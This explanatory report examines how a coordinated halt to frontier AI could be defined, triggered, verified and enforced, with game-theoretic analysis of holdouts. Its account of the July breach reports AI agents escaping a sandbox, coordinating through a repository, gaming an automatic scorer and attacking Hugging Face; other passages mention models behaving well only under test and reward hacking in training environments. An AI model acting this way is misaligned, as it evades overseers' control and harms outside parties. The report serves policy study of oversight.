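# Coordinating a halt to frontier AI development: how much agreement is enough, and what to do about developers who refuse

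## What a halt to frontier AI would be, and who has called for one

A halt to frontier AI development is an agreed or imposed stop to work on the next, more capable generation of AI models. It can last for a fixed time or until the parties meet some condition, and most writers on the subject call it a pause. The idea became widely known in 2023. By December 2026, the heads of the largest American laboratories had said that progress should slow down, and OpenAI had once interrupted its own training. No joint halt was in force.

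Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that can train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States these are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI; Chinese developers are not far behind. A halt is meant to prevent or delay the next capability increment, which is the next step up in what the best models can do, while other work can continue. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a halt to training new models above a certain level. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explains that AI research in general and the sale of existing products could have continued.

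Pacing is weaker than a halt because capability keeps rising, only more slowly. A permanent ban is stronger because it has no end date. The best-known call for a prohibition is a 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Its 134,015 signatories want a prohibition that would end only once scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would apply to superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, so a developer could comply and still train next year's model, at least until someone showed that the model was superintelligent.

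To train a frontier model, a developer runs tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. During the run, software adjusts the model's internal numbers using vast amounts of text, code and practice tasks. Beforehand, the developer runs many smaller experiments to find out what is worth doing at full scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the human work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines and monitoring the run) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Few organisations can do all of this, which is a large part of why some people think a halt is possible.

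The human share of the work is shrinking, though. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor with little or no human involvement. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but the company's internal figures point in that direction. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The best model of May 2025 made it about three times as fast, and the best of April 2026 about 52 times. People are still better at choosing which problems are worth working on. If they lost that advantage too, the pace of progress would depend on the supply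 of chips and hardly at all on staff, and the time between advances could become too short for anyone to make decisions. Favaro and Clark also worry that small faults in a model's behaviour might compound as models build their successors.

Advocates of a halt argue that it would give people time to find out whether a model is safe and to fix it if it isn't. That work includes testing the model, studying what goes on inside it, and building the monitoring and security to contain it. Competition leaves too little time for this, because a developer who stops to do the work expects a rival to ship first. If all developers stopped together, they could do the work without any of them falling behind.

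### From the 2023 letter to the Hugging Face breach

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large risks from technology, published its letter on 22 March 2023. Signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. No laboratory stopped, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up.

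Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the 2023 call for a six-month pause made little sense at the time. He doubts that anyone could have used the six months well, because models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what their makers intend) was, he says, like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it has less force against the rest of the letter. The signatories also wanted auditors, new regulators and a system for tracking large pools of computing power, none of which had to wait for better models.

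The question of a halt came up again in 2026, this time from the developers. In June Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI had an accident in July.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI, the models escaped the sandbox and broke into the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data.

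The agents, which were separate copies of the models, had turned an internal software repository into a message board. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents began by trying to cheat, and many treated their assigned tasks as impossible and looked for the answers elsewhere or for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Avcioglu (2026) writes in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told the public on 21 July.

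The attack did little damage, but it alarmed people because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together. The fullest outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents' misconduct stretched over two months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

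### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the same month, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, while press reports give a total above 1,200. The signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. They ask only that the US government support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

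They asked for the ability to slow or stop AI development, but left open whether anyone should use it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which may be one reason it is so mild.

The signatories' personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes less enthusiastic signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start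 designing the mechanisms themselves before the US government steps in. The number of signatures is good evidence that people inside the companies think the tools are missing, but poor evidence of how many would vote to use them.

### Amodei's three steps and the answers to them

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further and said that the slowing should begin. Amodei gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI was helping to build it; and a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one at OpenAI could, perhaps within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

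1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back may break the law.
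3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped it would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan does include a pause, as the last part of its third step. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists the possible agreements between governments he described, from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a "full pacing, or even 'pause'". He also argued that if the democracies alone slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, so he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of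 China.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals agreed with Dario Amodei within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too.

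Their endorsements were narrower than the headlines suggested. Altman said that progress would stay rapid, though slower than it could be. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. On that reading, development would continue on schedule. None of them named a rate or a date. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian laboratory Cohere, objected to the plan itself, arguing that a few commercially aligned companies in one country should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

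President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He said the country could have guardrails, then wrote the next day that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that he also called the companies' concern "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who considers the risks overblown. David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, wrote that laboratories frightened by their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

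Chinese hostility was directed mostly at the chip restrictions. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run *Global Times*, described the plan as choking China off first and negotiating afterwards. *China Daily*, also state-run, saw an attempt to blunt Chinese competition but accepted that some risks need joint handling and urged the two countries to cooperate on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. These reactions don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer to slow down that came without export controls, since nobody had made one.

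By November the White House had endorsed similar steps in an accord with the industry, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was asking for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant party joined, which the essay leaves unclear. Universal participation would remove only the first of his three reasons.

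People who want a halt now are therefore a minority among those in the news. One is Senator Bernie Sanders, who is pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. The signatories of 2023 wanted a halt at the time. Most of the laboratories' leaders and staff have asked for slower progress, or for the ability to stop later.

### What a working halt has to do

Even the ability to stop later takes a good deal of building. The tasks come roughly in this order:

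1. Say what stops. The parties need a line between forbidden and permitted work, and Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.
2. Learn who would carry on, and why. A developer who doubts the danger needs a different answer from one who fears it and expects to be overtaken.
3. Secure enough agreement. Anthropic thinks this means several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions. One company can stop tomorrow, but by Anthropic's reckoning that mainly changes who is in front.
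4. Check it. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead.
5. Deal with refusals. A holdout, who openly declines to join, and a defector, who joins and then breaks the agreement, can each bring the next increment about while everyone else waits.

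## Deciding what must stop and what sets the halt off

A halt can apply at any of the stages a frontier model goes through before release. In pretraining, the slowest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good answers, which teaches it to solve science problems, write software and act as an assistant. Before the model is released, staff test it and start using it in their own work, which now includes work on the next model.

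### What each kind of stop leaves running

The parties could forbid new large training runs. Anthropic imposed this on itself in November 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledges that they will recover some of the lost time. A halt like this also leaves a large gap, because developers can still do more RL on models they have already pretrained. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reckons that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the pretraining stage.

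Holding back releases is easier to agree on but does less. It keeps a new model away from people who would misuse it and gives testers more time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count it as pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratory grow as fast as before. Holding back American models would also slow Chinese developers, who learn a good deal from them. If that learning is worth about six months of progress, delaying each release by an extra six months would cancel roughly all of it. But a ban on release would not have prevented the July breach at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

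Once a dangerous model exists, the way to prevent that sort of accident is to stop using it internally. OpenAI has partly done this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that in September they paused both training and evaluation of their most capable models to do safety and security work. Pausing evaluation can improve safety too, since the July breach began during an evaluation. But nobody can find out whether a model is safe without running it, so a long halt on internal use would need an exception for testing under tight containment, and the exception would need limits of its own.

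The parties could also leave all of this alone and forbid only one use of a new model, namely building its successor.

### A waiting period before a model builds the next one

Anthropic has adopted a rule of this last kind. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. He argues that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to.

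At the present pace, a 14-day wait would slow a company very little, because it could keep using its previous model and would lose only the new model's extra contribution over those two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have a noticeable effect. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic trained new internal models in August, September and November 2026. If Anthropic had to wait 60 to 90 days each time, its researchers would usually be working with a model one or two steps behind the newest.

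The rule makes more sense as insurance against a much faster loop. Suppose each generation of AI systems could design and train the next in a few days. A 14-day wait would then allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. This is why Amodei can describe the aim as a speed limit and still say that he opposes a pause, since the limit would hardly matter until AI systems can build their own successors.

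It also applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to prove danger first, and little is lost if the model is harmless. Its weak points are that someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and someone has to separate capabilities research from safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes the second distinction for itself. That distinction is also blurry, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. And two weeks may be too short to find what is wrong, given that the misconduct of OpenAI's agents stretched over two months.

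### A failed test, and who else must stop

A waiting period applies equally to every new model. The older idea is for everyone to halt together, but only when a test has found something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, developed it in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Unlike the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had asked for that spring, their scheme has no fixed date or duration and can be triggered any number of times.

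Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme has five steps. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and publishes no related research. The other developers receive notice and do the same. During the pause, the developer contains the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably with an outside body overseeing the work. Work resumes once the model has met a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest could be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

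A developer cannot restrict access to a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work), because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Participants would therefore have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models well before any model failed a test.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they find them. The difficulty is who would make laboratories do this, and their paper offers several answers.

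The weakest version is voluntary pausing. Developers publish their test results, outsiders comment, and public pressure is meant to make developers pause when a model fails. Whistleblowers are the only check. This was close to what developers were already doing in 2023, so it would require little change, but its proposers would prefer any of their other versions. Money, prestige or national interest may outweigh public pressure, publishing bad results invites bad press, and a company that runs its own tests can run them so that its models pass.

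Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures and to pause when anyone's model fails. Signatories monitor one another, an arbitrator settles disputes, and whoever breaks the contract pays a penalty. Alternatively, an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership, which might also reduce antitrust risk. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign. They also noted that courts in many legal systems can't easily force a party to carry out a contract, so a company that thought its next model was worth more than the penalty could pay and keep developing.

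Alaga and Schuett prefer a mutual auditor, one outside organisation that tests the models of all participating developers, tells them all when a model fails, and decides when they may resume. Every developer then faces the same tests and thresholds, and the auditor's access to the models lets it partly check that the pause is real. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 are similar, but they were promised only access, whereas Alaga and Schuett's auditor also orders the pause. Companies seem unlikely to hand over that power when a pause could cost them billions of dollars. Using several auditors would spread the power around, but it would also let a developer who had fallen behind look among them for a failed test that would make the leaders wait.

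Two further objections apply however the parties organise the testing. Testers check whether a model can do something dangerous by trying to make it do so, and careless testers could cause a real accident. The July breach is the obvious example. Also, by the time a model fails a test, it may already be so dangerous that stopping its training is not enough.

In the strictest version, the law requires both the testing and the pause. A regulator receives the notice of failure, alerts the other developers, can impose fines, and decides when work resumes.

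Alaga and Schuett did not say how bad a result counts as failure, or how alike two models must be for a failure in one to stop the other. If these thresholds are too low, one laboratory's odd result shuts down the whole industry, and after two such false alarms developers will ignore the third. If they are too high, dangerous models pass. Models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested and may behave well only until the test ends, which makes missed alarms more likely.

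A developer that sets its own threshold can also remove it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who charges that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

### Compute, capability scores, incidents and the speed of research

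For years, computing power seemed the most practical trigger for a halt. A developer, auditor or cloud provider can count the arithmetic operations in a training run with little need for interpretation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this measure made sense when better models needed ever more chips and energy, scarce resources that regulators can track, and when the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. They use it to impose safety duties, but a halt could use the same threshold.

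A halt triggered by any training run above 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that these models had used less than that, and in many cases far less, as 机器之心 reports. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 in the rules for large developers. That would catch more models, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run passing 10^26, because better methods now contribute more than bigger runs. A lower threshold would therefore help only for a while, and it would stop more harmless models each year. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, RL and generating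 synthetic training data all use it. This suggests that a limit on a company's total research computing would stay effective longer than a limit per run, though inspectors would then have to know what every chip was doing.

Measuring capability directly avoids the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Anyone can calculate the score for a released model, but for an unreleased one, outsiders depend on the developer or on an evaluator inside the company. A halt could begin when a model reaches a given score, or when scores start rising too fast.

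The second option is difficult because measures of AI progress disagree about when it sped up and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, while METR's measure of how long a task models can complete shows a 40% acceleration in October of that year. It is also hard to tell whether a jump will last. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained in two months of spring 2026 what would normally take about half a year. The paper raises the question of whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, which can't be determined from one model. Parties who stop at the first jump will sometimes halt unnecessarily, but if they wait for two or three more models to confirm a trend, those models will already exist.

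*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the deeper objection that benchmark scores rank models without measuring the distance between them. A small gain in score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If that is right, a threshold at a particular score still makes sense because it needs only the ranking, but a limit on points gained per year doesn't, because it depends on the distances.

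Incidents can trigger a halt without any measurement, and they are the only trigger known to have made a frontier developer stop. OpenAI paused training after the July breach. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, during what Brockman called a security sprint, the company also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems. Nothing obliged other developers to stop. An incident also triggers a halt only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI noticed the July breach only after the downloads had ended, and a company that fears a halt has a reason not to look too hard for incidents.

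People can agree that an incident happened and still disagree about its cause. Calvin complains that after Claude models had hacked strangers' systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that this was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter. If misconfiguration was the cause, the developer could fix the test set-up and continue, but the case for stopping would be much stronger if the models' aims were at fault. The company that would have to stop should not be the one to decide which explanation is correct.

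The last candidate trigger is a measured speed-up of AI research by AI. It comes closest to what Amodei and others fear, and it is the hardest for outsiders to see. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks do not reveal it, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the arms treaties of the Cold War. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The internal figures also depend on definitions. Claude reportedly "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, but a small change in what counts as leading would change that figure substantially.

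A false alarm from this trigger would stop a company whose progress had sped up for ordinary reasons, such as more chips or better ideas from its staff. Missing a real case would be worse than with the other triggers, because if each generation of AI does build the next one faster, the time left to decide shrinks while people argue over the data.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that might catch such a speed-up early. It rests on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The tester takes text that the model has not seen in training and goes through it word by word (strictly, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one). At each step the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next. For N words,

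$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose the text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The natural logarithms of these add up to about −5.55. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.386, and the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, here 1.386, and call it log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss.

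Pachocki's post of 22 November gave OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models, tested on code from the company's own codebase. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the abilities he thinks arrived at each level. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing before it answered. Major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began answering open mathematical questions one after another. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the 0.76 model. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

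Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers now monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Pachocki expects auditing methods to become less effective as models improve, and he suggests a successor to this kind of monitoring as one milestone. On 30 November Altman and Brockman backed the plan in broader terms. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold, and they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

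Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it puts broad ability into one number and does not max out as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before RL, the stage in which a model first learns to act, so a limit could stop a model fairly early. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

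There may be little time to fill those gaps. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. If that pace held, the company would reach 0.70, the near edge of Pachocki's window, about two and a half months later.

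The same curve shows how hard it is to interpret a speed-up. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI risk, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. METR found no matching jump in the Epoch index. Someone who had agreed to halt when AI began to accelerate AI research could not tell from this curve whether to halt.

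Pachocki himself lists weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so a small drop near that limit may correspond to a large increase in ability. Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, because each uses its own training data and test text.

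The last of these looks the easiest to fix. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was fair because both companies split text into tokens the same way. For developers who split it differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring per byte of text, which avoids the problem. The industry would still need common test texts that no developer had trained on, and presumably a neutral body to keep them secret.

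### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses in return. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

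First, loss doesn't measure whatever RL adds. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from 机器之心. Losses are comparable only within one company because each company used its own test text.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
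| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model, producing both a false alarm and a missed one. This counts against a limit on loss alone, but less against OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity alongside other measurements. Over the longer run, the two columns do move together. Loss seems to indicate roughly which era a model belongs to, but not much about its rank within that era.

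Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can game the measure. A developer near a limit could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the model) falls towards the end of training, adding a second training objective, or leaving the test text in a slightly different format from what the model is used to. None of this has to be deliberate cheating, since the company no longer has a reason to keep its loss low. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a bad figure wouldn't hurt sales. A company that wanted to look weak on a capability index, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

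This argument is persuasive if the index measures the product on sale. But the models that matter most in a halt are unreleased, so they have no customers to disappoint, and a developer could make them underperform on the benchmarks too. The obvious answer is to have evaluators inside the company, and Kaplan wants them to test unreleased models.

The third drawback is that developers under a cap would put smaller, cheaper pretrained models through much heavier RL, and might even slip ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan thinks that would be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and a flaw in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means. He cites an automated alignment audit of four models that went through later training together. Misalignment scores fell as the pretrained model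 grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

The evidence covers only four models, and the one with the best results, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may come from behaving better under test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also concedes OpenAI's main worry, that models with lower loss can be harder to monitor because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He expects the monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, while OpenAI doubts that monitoring will keep up. Neither company has published anything that settles the question.

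Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning instead of setting a limit on it. The proposal adds a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up research and how far people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would have access to unreleased models, and each new model would go through a waiting period before being used in capabilities research.

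That covers more of the danger than loss does, but it gives up the main advantage of a single number, which is that there is less to argue about. When several measures disagree, somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the line, and OpenAI accepted in its post of 30 November that applying shared standards will take "some degree of judgment". Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thinks that staying in control would require capping the rate of progress, but according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, he knows of no good way to set the cap.

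## Why one developer may carry on when the others stop

Even after developers have agreed on what must stop and the trigger for a halt has been met, one of them may start training its next model. It may do this because its rivals have not stopped, or even though they have, and the two cases call for different remedies. A developer that fears being overtaken would stop if it could be sure the others would too, so an agreement that everyone can check might be enough. But if a developer wants to be the only one at the frontier, it is most tempted to continue when everyone else has stopped, so an agreement helps only if violations are penalized.

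Laboratories talk almost entirely about rivals who have not stopped. Axios described their position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if all slowed down but whoever slows alone loses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making the same argument about countries: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Neither argument shows what the speaker would do if the rivals did stop. Amodei's essay left open whether he would want a pause that everyone joined, and thezvi presumes that he would not.

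### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to go after the stag if the other will and after a hare if not. Hunters who trust each other can therefore cooperate without a contract, but the prisoners need one because each gains by defecting even if he trusts the other to cooperate.

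Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to assume that a race is a prisoner's dilemma. He gives an example, with illustrative numbers, of two countries racing to build superintelligence, which applies equally well to two companies. If you build it and your rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on your terms. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and any surviving order is on the rival's terms. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order is somewhere in between.

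If your rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too, even for a small chance of coming first, because your winning would mean both a lower risk and a better world for you if people survive. Carlsmith notes that this argument is harder to make if you are the less careful of the two. It can fail altogether if two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, since each adds its own chance of going wrong. Slowing down may then be best whatever the rival does.

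If the rival has stopped, the comparison is between going on alone and keeping to a joint halt. Count extinction as worth nothing. Going on alone is better when

$$(1-\text{risk alone})\times\text{value of winning} > (1-\text{risk after a joint halt})\times\text{value of sharing}$$

With Carlsmith's figures, the left side is 0.5 times the value of winning and the right side is 0.9 times the value of sharing. A developer therefore gains by carrying on when the other stops only if winning is worth more than 1.8 times as much as sharing. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if the ratio is above 1.8 and a stag hunt if it is below. The table below uses his risks, sets the value of sharing at 1, and gives each developer an even chance of coming first if both carry on.

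| | Winning worth 1.5, losing worth 0.5 | Winning worth 2, losing worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| You go on, the rival halts | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| You halt, the rival goes on | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both go on | 0.475 | 0.50 |

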